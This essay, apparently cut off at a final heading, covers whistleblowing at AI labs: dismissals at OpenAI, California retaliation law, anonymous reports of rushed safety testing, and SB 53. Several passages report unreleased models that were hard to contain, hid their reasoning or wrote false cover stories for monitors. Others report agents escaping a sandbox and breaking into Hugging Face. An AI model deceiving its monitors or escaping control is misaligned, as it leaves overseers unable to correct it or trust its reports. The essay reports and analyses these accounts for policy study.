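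OpenAI gave him other reasons too. It complained that he had been unforthcoming during the investigation, because he could not at first remember who had received the document, and it objected to how he had discussed policy with outsiders. But he also says the company told him it was firing him, rather than just warning him again, because of the earlier warning over the memo.

OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's questions for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. A spokesperson told The New York Times the following month that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised had not led to his departure. Aschenbrenner could speak because he had refused to sign an exit NDA, giving up equity worth close to $1 million. Unlike Kokotajlo, he had no vested shares, because OpenAI dismissed him just before the first instalment was due.

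### Beiermeister's objections to adult mode

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would produce erotica for verified adults. Thubron (2026) reports in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* that the company planned to launch this "adult mode" in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's advisory council on well-being and AI had asked the company to reconsider, and Beiermeister opposed the plan too. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that she also raised child-safety concerns and that OpenAI dismissed her within weeks.

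She had been on leave. OpenAI told her the dismissal was related to sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by The Currency. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

### How an employee proves retaliation

In a retaliation case, the employee must prove on the balance of probabilities that she made a protected disclosure, that her employer knew or suspected this, that it punished her, and that the disclosure contributed to the punishment.

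The causal link between the report and the dismissal is usually the most contested point, because few managers write down an unlawful motive and many have several reasons for dismissing someone. Courts often use a three-step test from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), a discrimination case. The employee presents some initial evidence, the employer states a lawful reason, and the employee must then prove that this reason is a pretext. She can lose under this test if the stated reason was genuine, even if her report also counted against her.

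California's Labor Code is more favorable to whistleblowers. Under Section 1102.6, an employee has to show only that her disclosure was a "contributing factor" in her punishment, meaning one of the reasons for it, even if others mattered more. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons if she had said nothing.

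California judges tell juries that clear and convincing evidence must show that something is highly probable. Suppose a jury finds that an employee's warning played some part in her dismissal, but thinks it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed her anyway. The company would win on the balance of probabilities, but it should lose under section 1102.6, which requires clear and convincing evidence, since few people would call 60% highly probable.

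The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that section 1102.6 replaces the three-step test in these cases. Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, had reported his supervisor for telling him to mix slow-selling paint to the wrong tint so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a retailer. PPG dismissed him, citing poor sales. A federal trial judge had ruled against him because he could not prove this reason was a pretext, and the California court decided he didn't have to. The court also held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023) that a report can be protected even if the employer already knew about the violation. This helps safety researchers because their managers have often seen the same test results.

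Sarbanes-Oxley works in much the same way. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, told his supervisor that the trading desk was pressing him to skew his supposedly independent reports. UBS dismissed him and he won a jury trial, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the jury had not had to find that UBS intended to retaliate. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that the law does not require proof of such intent. In 2025 the appeals court ordered a new trial on narrower grounds. The judge had told jurors that Murray's warning need only have "tended to affect" the decision to dismiss him, but the law requires that it actually contributed.

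Employers can still win retaliation cases. In *Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento* (2022), a California appeals court accepted that the county would have removed an employee for insubordination and dishonesty even if she had not complained.

Since 2024, section 98.6 of the Labor Code has given employees a presumption of retaliation at the start of a case if their employer punished them within 90 days of certain protected activities, including whistleblowing. The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence.

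### The two dismissals under California law

Aschenbrenner's account is strong on causation, because if OpenAI's representatives said what he remembers, they admitted that the memo contributed to his dismissal. The remark would also damage the company's defence, because it implies that without the memo he would have received only a warning for sharing the document. A court would want the text of the first warning, any notes of the dismissal meeting, the recollections of the other people there, and evidence of how OpenAI treated other employees who sent documents to outsiders. The company's case would be stronger if OpenAI dismissed Izmailov for a similar leak and he had never complained about security.

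However, his claim would probably fail before a court reached any of this. A board member may well count as someone with authority over an employee, but Aschenbrenner would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that the memo revealed a breach of a law or rule. Poor security is not in itself illegal, and he named no law in the interview. Sarbanes-Oxley did not cover OpenAI, a private company, and SB 53 did not yet exist. So even if everything he says is true, section 1102.5 may have allowed OpenAI to dismiss him for writing to its board.

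Beiermeister might find it easier to show that she made a protected disclosure. Sexual material involving children is illegal, and laws also restrict what companies may show to minors. Section 1102.5 would cover her if she told a superior that OpenAI was breaking one of these laws, but not if she only thought that adult mode was unwise. OpenAI had not launched the product, so a court might also ask what violation she could have been reporting. Much would depend on exactly what she said and to whom.

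The public evidence of causation in her case is little more than timing. Altman announced adult mode in mid-October, less than 90 days before her dismissal in early January, so the presumption would cover any protected objection she made after the announcement. (Aschenbrenner's dismissal came several months after his warning, probably too late for the presumption to apply.) OpenAI could respond by citing the discrimination complaint, which would be a legitimate and independent reason to dismiss her if it was true or if the company honestly believed it after a proper investigation. The date of that complaint is one of the most important missing facts, because retaliation looks less likely if her colleague complained before she objected to adult mode.

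A court would also ask who investigated the complaint, who made the decision, and whether OpenAI had kept other executives after similar findings. OpenAI could be liable even if the person who dismissed her did not know about her objections. In *Reeves v. Safeway Stores* (2004), a California appeals court held that an employer can be liable when a manager with an unlawful motive starts an investigation and an unaware superior acts on the result.

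Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, argue that almost no one can prove that Beiermeister's dismissal was retaliation. This is true of outsiders. Beiermeister herself could demand OpenAI's internal records, but only after filing a lawsuit. If the records showed that a protected objection had played any part in her dismissal, OpenAI would bear the heavier burden of proof.

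### When asking for comments becomes a leak

Aschenbrenner told Patel that it was "totally normal" at OpenAI to share safety ideas with outside researchers. Researchers usually send drafts to colleagues elsewhere because, after months on a project, they stop noticing its weak points.

An employee breaches a confidentiality agreement by giving non-public information it covers to anyone the company has not authorised to receive it. Such agreements generally make no exception for seeking advice, and it doesn't matter that the recipient is trustworthy or told nobody else. The information doesn't need to be valuable enough to count as a trade secret.

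Aschenbrenner had removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and the outside readers could not open a link to internal slides. This shows good faith, but an employee's judgement of what is sensitive does not normally bind the company. His better argument is that the planning dates were already public, and confidentiality agreements usually exclude public information. OpenAI had announced in 2023 that it aimed to solve the problem of controlling superhuman AI within four years. But a published research goal differs somewhat from an internal planning assumption. The other half of the disputed line, about not setting timelines for preparedness, reads more like an insider's criticism.

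A tester can sometimes easily discuss a doubt about an evaluation without revealing anything confidential. Suppose her company gives a model ten attempts at a dangerous task, sees ten failures and concludes that the model can't do it. She can ask a statistician at another organisation how much ten failures prove, without mentioning the task or the model. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), so the result is weak evidence. But if she thinks the testers misread the transcripts, nobody can check this without seeing them, and sending them would almost certainly breach her contract.

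Informal customs are a poor defence for employees. If a company tolerates outside review for years without written rules, hundreds of people may break their agreements, and the company can choose which of them to dismiss. A dismissed employee who had also made a protected disclosure could use this inconsistency as evidence that the company would not have punished her just for sharing work with outsiders. It would be little help to someone who had made no protected disclosure.

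### Three more dismissals in autumn 2026

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had led work arguing that people should preserve their ability to read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, all three had warned inside OpenAI about new model designs that could be more capable but harder to understand or control.

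OpenAI suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Balesni said he had shown Greenblatt a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning, after removing company secrets and getting OpenAI's permission to discuss it with him. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Greenblatt was helping with that investigation, and Korbak had written to him on OpenAI's systems and on Signal, a private messaging app. All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies passing any to reporters.

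Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him only that he was being fired for the way he communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email as the reason for firing her. She had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and said she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it.

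OpenAI's public statement refers to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" published by the three dismissed employees, but does not describe the breach (ETV Bharat, *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'*, 2026). *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that the company told reporters the three had violated policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI denies dismissing them for raising concerns.

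An employer may have honest reasons for being vague about a dismissal, such as protecting the privacy of other staff. Vagueness also has a tactical advantage, because a dismissed employee can try to disprove a specific reason. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, suggested that OpenAI may have learned this from Aschenbrenner, whose detailed account of the reasons he was given made the company look worse.

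The law probably did not protect whatever the researchers shared with Greenblatt or METR. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who knew of no law covering disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He reserved judgement on whether OpenAI had acted rightly. SB 53 might protect the researchers' warnings to their own managers if those warnings described a specific and substantial danger. But if an employee also confides in an outsider, her employer may have an independent reason to dismiss her, and would then only have to prove that it would have done so for that reason alone.

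In their letter, the three wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety groups. By the end of October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

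Anthropic adopted a clearer rule that autumn, when it gave METR staff access to its systems similar to that of its own employees. Under the rule, employees should share information with METR staff, except in categories Anthropic considers likely to leak. With a rule like this, most researchers would not have to guess whether a conversation could get them fired. But the exceptions include model architecture, so an Anthropic researcher who worried, as Balesni did, that a new design was making a model's reasoning unreadable could not show METR the design.

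## Anonymous accounts to the press of rushed or unreliable tests

Some employees and outside testers take their doubts about evaluations to journalists on condition of anonymity. OpenAI confirmed much of what such sources said about the testing of GPT-4o in 2024. Later documents partly support a 2025 report that the company had cut its testing from months to days. Outsiders can check very little of what employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November 2026.

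### GPT-4o's week of tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. In July, The Washington Post reported (in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal) that some of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet the leaders' launch date. The Post cited three anonymous sources "familiar with the matter" who feared retaliation, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process." Testers had fitted the evaluations into a single week, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

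This was a complaint about procedure. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and nobody in the story claimed that it was dangerous.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but said the launch had been stressful. A representative of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, gave a fuller defence. He confirmed that the tests had been done in a single week and thought this was enough, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". His team had rehearsed beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could start as soon as the model arrived. In April he had also agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the team found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o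 that the team had already tested.

The plan is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI had committed to a launch before it knew the results. But it could work only if an alarming result came before the launch, and a later article described one that came afterward.

### The disputed persuasion rating

For the Fortune article *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) interviewed current and former OpenAI employees and people familiar with its operations. All asked for anonymity because they feared violating their NDAs. One said that teams had nine days to assess GPT-4o and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. OpenAI wanted to launch the model before Google's developer conference, which began on 14 May. Murati had sometimes delayed earlier launches when safety teams asked for more time, but this time she refused.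 By the launch, the team had preliminarily judged the model safe but had not entirely finished or verified its tests.

According to the same source, a safety researcher later found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, the ability to change people's views or get them to do something. OpenAI had rated the risk "medium". The researcher told colleagues it might be "high", and OpenAI had said it would not release a model rated high. This allegation is more serious than the complaint about long hours because it concerns the model itself.

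OpenAI did not deny that later tests had produced higher ratings, but it blamed a methodological flaw in those tests and said that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely. There may well have been a flaw. For example, if testers compare how far the model's arguments and those of human writers change people's minds, poor human writers will make the model look more persuasive than it is. The article does not describe the flaw, and an outsider would need the test materials to judge. OpenAI's point about safe use is weaker, since people whom a chatbot talks into a false belief rarely notice, let alone report it.

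Later evaluations are unlikely to settle the dispute. In April 2025, OpenAI said it would stop assessing its models for persuasion risk before release (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

Kahn and colleagues also reported a dispute over o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI launched in September 2024. A source said that some staff considered it too inconsistent and not safe enough to release, and that the company overruled them. OpenAI responded with a statement from two members of its board's safety committee, who called the evaluations rigorous. Neither the source nor the committee members cited a test result.

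### From months to days

Held told the Post in 2024 that OpenAI would allow more time for testing in future. Nine months later, the Financial Times published *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). According to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, told the newspaper that they had "just days" to evaluate new models, compared with several months in the past. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some had less than a week, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. A current tester called the change "reckless".

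*OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (TechBriefly, 2025) reports that someone who had tested GPT-4 argued for more time because some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Outsource Accelerator quotes a former member of OpenAI's technical staff who complained that the company was testing "checkpoints", versions saved partway through training, and then releasing a different model.

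Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had a "good balance" between speed and thoroughness. In this reply he defended the tests but did not deny that they were shorter.

Five days after the story, OpenAI released two models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) reported in their system card that METR, an outside tester, had worked on earlier checkpoints of the models over 15 days. METR wrote that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time", with only simple software to help the model use tools, and that more effort would probably have drawn out better performance. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reproduces the statement. METR thus confirmed the anonymous testers' main worry under its own name. Still, 15 days is longer than "just days" suggests, and OpenAI says it also gave outside assessors the final candidates for launch.

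Testing a checkpoint instead of the final model matters more when the checkpoint scores close to the threshold. Suppose a company sets its threshold at 60% on a test, and the last weeks of training usually add five points. A checkpoint that scores 20% gives good reason to think the final model is below the threshold, but a checkpoint that scores 57% does not.

The number of days is also an imperfect measure of how much testing was done. Some of GPT-4's six months presumably went on designing tests that later teams could reuse, and automated tests can do in an afternoon what once took people weeks. But automated tests find only the dangers that someone has thought to look for. Some of GPT-4's capabilities took two months to find, which is a reason to give people time to explore a model as well.

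OpenAI made a related admission that spring. According to NBC Los Angeles' *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products*, it released a model in April even though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "off", and later wrote that this was "the wrong call". More days of testing might have changed nothing, because the testers had found the problem in time and OpenAI had not acted on it.

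### Axios's report on unreleased models

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic, some of whom worked outside both companies. Mills does not specify how many of the others worked at each company or how many sources had run tests themselves.

The sources said that many employees no longer believe the most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or writing a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. This last claim matters most for evaluations, because testers read a model's chain of thought to see whether it is cheating or has recognised the test. If the chain of thought is false, finding no sign of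 either is weak evidence that neither happened.

The sources disagreed about what should happen next. Some thought the problems could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also debate about keeping the best models for internal use.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. In their published replies, neither spokesperson confirmed or denied what the sources said about the tests.

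Some public evidence fits their account. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that it had paused some training and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to bring the model up to its internal safety standards. But a company that delays a model presumably expects to make it safe eventually, which the most pessimistic employees doubt. Mills also cites the Hugging Face break-in and mathematical proofs that unreleased models helped to produce. The proofs are evidence of the models' ability, but not of whether they can be controlled. The break-in shows a failure of control, but it happened in July and involved only OpenAI's models.

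The Axios report names no test and gives no score, date or number of attempts. In 2026 the companies therefore had no claim to answer as definite as the one OpenAI's representative could confirm or deny in 2024, that testing had taken a week. The report may have been vague to protect its sources, since only a few people run any particular test and a precise result could point to one of them.

### Claims about procedure, models and the future

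Newspaper stories often mix complaints about how a company tested a model with claims that the model is dangerous and with general fear of AI, although each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Subject | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Testers had about a week for GPT-4o | Procedure | Calendars and test logs; OpenAI's representative confirmed it |
| Outside testers received earlier checkpoints | Procedure | Test records; OpenAI's system card confirmed it for METR's work on o3 |
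| GPT-4o exceeded the persuasion threshold | Model | Materials and results from both sets of tests |
| Unreleased models write cover stories | Model | Transcripts, with evidence of how the model really reached its answer |
| Executives will choose profit over safety | Future conduct | The executives' decisions, once they have made them |

Insiders are most reliable when they describe how tests were run. A tester knows directly how many days she had, but she has to interpret results to judge whether a model is dangerous, and a colleague may interpret the same results differently, as seems to have happened over persuasion. Her fears about the future are better informed than most people's, but they are still predictions.

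Rushed testing shows that the company had weaker grounds than it should have had for calling the model safe. But a bad procedure does not show that the model is dangerous. A company could test a harmless model for two days, or test a dangerous one for six months without noticing the danger.

Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra did not always properly explain how the company had performed its evaluations.

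### How reporters protect and check their sources

A source who is anonymous to readers is usually known to the reporter, who can check that she holds the job she claims. They agree in advance whether the reporter may quote her and how the article will describe her. A vaguer description protects her better but tells readers less, since "a person familiar with the matter" could be a tester, an executive, an investor or someone's former colleague.

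Reporters who cover AI companies often ask employees to write to them on Signal, as one did at the end of a Verge article about GPT-4o that TechYes copied. California's constitution stops judges from holding reporters in contempt for refusing to name a source, but it does not stop an employer from looking for the source.

A reporter can corroborate a claim by asking for documents, finding a second person with direct knowledge, and putting the claim to the company. The company's answer can be the best evidence in the story. The Post's three anonymous sources became much more credible once OpenAI's representative agreed that the tests took a week. He was also anonymous, but that mattered less because he was conceding a point against his employer's interest.

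### What readers cannot check

Several sources may be repeating one person. Suppose a reader gives a claim even odds of being true, and thinks each source is three times as likely to make it if it is true as if it is false. Three independent sources raise the odds to 27 to 1, or about 96%. If all three heard it from the same colleague, the odds are only 3 to 1, or 75%. Kahn and colleagues write that multiple sources independently confirmed aspects of the GPT-4o timeline that The Wall Street Journal had already reported. They do not specify which aspects, and a reader cannot tell whether the same people spoke to both publications.

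Readers also don't know how the sources came to speak to reporters. Three people who were there are enough to establish that a test lasted a week, but two dozen sources cannot show what "many employees" believe at two companies with thousands of staff between them. Satisfied testers have little reason to contact a journalist, so worried people are probably over-represented, although contracts and fear of dismissal keep many of them quiet. The Axios report is good evidence that serious doubts exist inside both companies, but poor evidence of how common they are.

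Anonymous sources' motives are also hard to judge. The Fortune article about GPT-4o also covered quarrels involving Altman, Murati and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A source who sided with one of them might have told the story of the launch in that person's favor. Some current employees described departing colleagues as too worried about safety ever to release a product. A reader who knew that a source held a grudge would want more evidence, though the grudge would not make the claim false.

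Anonymous sources may also have a financial motive now that Anthropic is publicly traded. A damaging story can benefit a competitor or someone betting against the shares, though most employees who hold shares would lose money. Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price for the first time in early trading on the day of the Axios report, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The timing does not prove that the report caused the fall.

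### Why the law prefers reports to government

The First Amendment restricts the government, so it does not stop a private company from dismissing an employee who talks to a newspaper. Whistleblower statutes protect some private employees, but rarely for reports to journalists. Boeing dismissed two auditors who had told a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's financial controls. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect them, because the law does not list the media among the recipients of protected reports.

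Legislators have some reason to favor disclosure to officials over disclosure to the press. An official may be able to demand the company's records and order it to act, which a newspaper cannot do, and a confidential report does not show attackers how to get around a model's safeguards. That risk is small, though, when an employee discloses only that testers had a week. Reporting to officials also works only if one of them has the power to act. In 2024 no rule required OpenAI to test GPT-4o for any particular length of time, so a regulator who received the complaint might have had nothing to enforce.

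Legal protection for whistleblowers sometimes extends to disclosures to the press. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government was cancelling marshals' overnight missions despite a warning about hijackings, and lost his job. The Supreme Court decided in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) that the law protecting federal employees could cover him. Federal labour law can also protect private-sector employees who speak to the press together about their working conditions. An OpenAI tester might therefore have been better protected in complaining about 20-hour days than in explaining what the tests had missed.

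Outside testers face stricter terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from their contracts. OpenAI has the right to approve publications, which it also had over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and can require testers to keep the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract secret. One excerpt allows disclosures required by law or a court order, but this exception does not cover a tester who volunteers her doubts to a journalist.

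Working within these terms can still improve an evaluation. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, OpenAI adopted five of the six most urgent recommendations and eight of 17 overall. But OpenAI treats earlier drafts of its paper as confidential, so it had METR delete a comparison between one of them and the published version. METR could tell readers that it had removed the comparison, but not what the differences were.

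After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved "to hear directly from these employees", IBTimes UK reported. Sarbanes-Oxley would protect an Anthropic employee who reasonably suspected a fraud on investors and told a member of Congress, but probably not one who told Axios.

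## California's SB 53 and the reporting policies of AI companies

The testers who had only a week with GPT-4o in 2024 could not name a rule that OpenAI had broken. Testers in a similar position now might be able to, under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, even if their employer has broken no law. It also requires large AI companies to follow their own safety frameworks, so an employee can report a broken promise about testing as a violation of the law.

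### The companies and employees it covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company can cross the threshold by continuing to train a model it already has. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must respect the whistleblower protections, but only large ones must publish a safety framework and run an anonymous reporting channel.

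The special protections apply to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Critical safety incidents include injuries after someone steals a model's weights, deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

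A researcher who tests whether models can help build biological weapons should qualify under SB 53, but an engineer who maintains the software that runs the tests might not. Gantt, a Harvard law student who compared SB 53 with a federal bill, thinks it is unclear which employees qualify.

### What they may report, and to whom

Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a problem to the California Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. She must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law's transparency rules.

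A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the things on a short list:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
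- escape the control of its developer or user.

The threshold sets a minimum size for the possible incident but no minimum probability. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 1% chance that a model will help someone carry out an attack that kills 200 people. The expected number of deaths is only two, but the incident would be large enough to meet the threshold, and she could argue that a 1% chance is material. If she were almost certain that the model would contribute to 100 separate incidents with ten deaths each, none of them would meet the threshold, even though 1,000 people would die in total.

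SB 53 does not list California's Office of Emergency Services as a recipient for covered employees' reports. Employees might still take a warning there, because the office collects reports of critical safety incidents from companies and the public. Someone who tells that office, and not the Attorney General, about a danger that breaks no law may lose the protection of SB 53, although section 1102.5 would still cover her if she reported a suspected violation.

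SB 53 also forbids a developer to make or enforce any rule or contract that prevents these disclosures. An agreement like OpenAI's old exit paperwork could not lawfully stop a covered employee from calling the Attorney General's hotline, but the company could still forbid her to give the same information to a journalist.

### The anonymous channel and the remedies

SB 53 requires a large developer to give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. The developer must send the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused. An OpenAI team first saw its agents' message board about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, so a quarterly report to directors could easily have come too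 late.

An employee may use this channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a violation, but to win a retaliation case under SB 53, she needs reasonable cause for her belief. A tester who honestly but carelessly misreads a log can therefore report her concern anonymously, but may have no case if the company identifies and dismisses her.

SB 53 gives covered employees the same favourable burden of proof as section 1102.6. If an employee wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

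She can also ask for an injunction during the case. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from reporting, and an appeal by the company does not suspend the order. An injunction could help an AI researcher more than damages several years later. An employee dismissed just before her first shares vest, as Aschenbrenner was, might persuade a judge to put the dismissal on hold until the case is decided.

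Covered employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and from 2027 must publish anonymised information about the reports every year. Until then, the public has no official figure for how many employees have used the law.

### Who and what it leaves out

A critic quoted by Gantt says SB 53 excludes well-qualified whistleblowers such as contractors, consultants and external auditors. An earlier draft would have covered contractors, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The law's definition of who is protected doesn't mention former employees either. Kodama and Chen describe the protections as applying to California-based staff, which would leave out the many Google DeepMind researchers in London.

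| Who reports | A catastrophic danger that breaks no law | A violation of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected by SB 53 | Protected by SB 53 and section 1102.5 |
| Other employee in California | Not protected by either | Protected by section 1102.5 |
| Contractor or outside tester | Not protected by SB 53 | Not protected by SB 53; unclear under section 1102.5 |

SB 53 also doesn't cover serious dangers that involve none of the behaviour it lists. The Institute for Law & AI imagined a company whose tests show that a model can give a terrorist extremely effective guidance on conventional explosives. The Institute was discussing an early draft with a threshold of 100 people, but the final law has a similar list, which does not include explosives. Gantt gives the example of a model that makes users emotionally dependent on it and contributes to psychotic episodes.

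KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in because the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. Nobody was hurt, and nothing public suggests that the damage came near $1 billion. KQED also gives a weaker, debatable reason, that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion applies to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

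An OpenAI employee who reported the message board to the Attorney General in June would have faced the same difficulty. The law's list includes cyberattacks without human oversight, but she would have had to argue that agents loose on the internet could foreseeably do a billion dollars in damage. In July she could have pointed to a real attack, but would still have had to argue about its scale.

### How a framework turns a doubt into a violation

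SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how it tests whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it chooses safeguards, and how it reviews the tests and safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments under the framework, their results, and how outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this summary.

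SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can sue to recover.

Since SB 53 took effect in 2026, a company that skips an evaluation it promised in its framework breaks the law, even if the model isn't dangerous, whereas previously it had usually broken only a promise. An employee who reports the skipped evaluation doesn't have to estimate how many people the model might kill. SB 53 therefore helps researchers who know only that their employer didn't evaluate a model properly and who would struggle to meet the substantial-danger test.

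SB 53 doesn't prescribe particular tests, so much depends on what the company promised. The law also protects reports of danger, which makes it better than the policy-based compromise that Bullock and Arnold criticised, but it is still much harder to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate testing" than a promise of ten days of testing with outside biologists.

Companies can also change their frameworks, and they have 30 days after a material change to publish and explain the new version. During that time, an employee might compare a launch with the published framework without knowing that her employer has already replaced it. Her mistake would be reasonable, and she should still have protection.

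### A skipped test

Suppose a large developer's framework promises that before it releases any new model, outside biologists will spend ten days trying to get the final version to help them build a weapon. A researcher who organises these sessions finds that the latest one has no transcripts. The person who books the biologists tells her that a manager cancelled it to meet the launch date. The system card reads, "We assessed biological risk in accordance with our framework, including with external experts." External experts had tested an earlier checkpoint, but nobody outside the company had tested the final version.

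She can report that the company may have violated SB 53 in two ways, by failing to comply with its framework and by publishing a misleading statement about its compliance. Each part of the sentence about external experts might be defensible on its own, since experts did test a version of the model, but SB 53 forbids misleading statements as well as false ones.

The company might reply that another team had run the session with different biologists. If so, she was wrong, but the missing transcripts and the booking clerk's account gave her reasonable cause. Her case would be weaker if she had merely heard nothing about a session. The company might also argue that the new model was a minor update of an old one. She would then need to check how the framework defines a new model.

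Or the company might say that whoever wrote the system card believed the session had taken place. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, so this defense could defeat her complaint about the system card. The law makes no such exception for skipping the test, so that part of her complaint could still stand.

She can report this to her manager, to the company's anonymous channel or to the Attorney General. If a software engineer had found the empty transcript folder, he could use most of the same routes under section 1102.5. The person who books the biologists has the best evidence, but neither law clearly protects him if he works for a contractor.

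The two violations could cost the company at most $2 million. If it expects the model to bring in $12 billion a year, that is about an hour and a half of revenue. The company would probably worry more about publicity and the chance that the Attorney General would look at its other launches.

If the framework had promised only "expert testing", and the company had given one biologist an afternoon with the model, the researcher might be just as worried but would struggle to name a violation. The framework rules work well when a company skips a promised test, but much less well when it runs the test badly.

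### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

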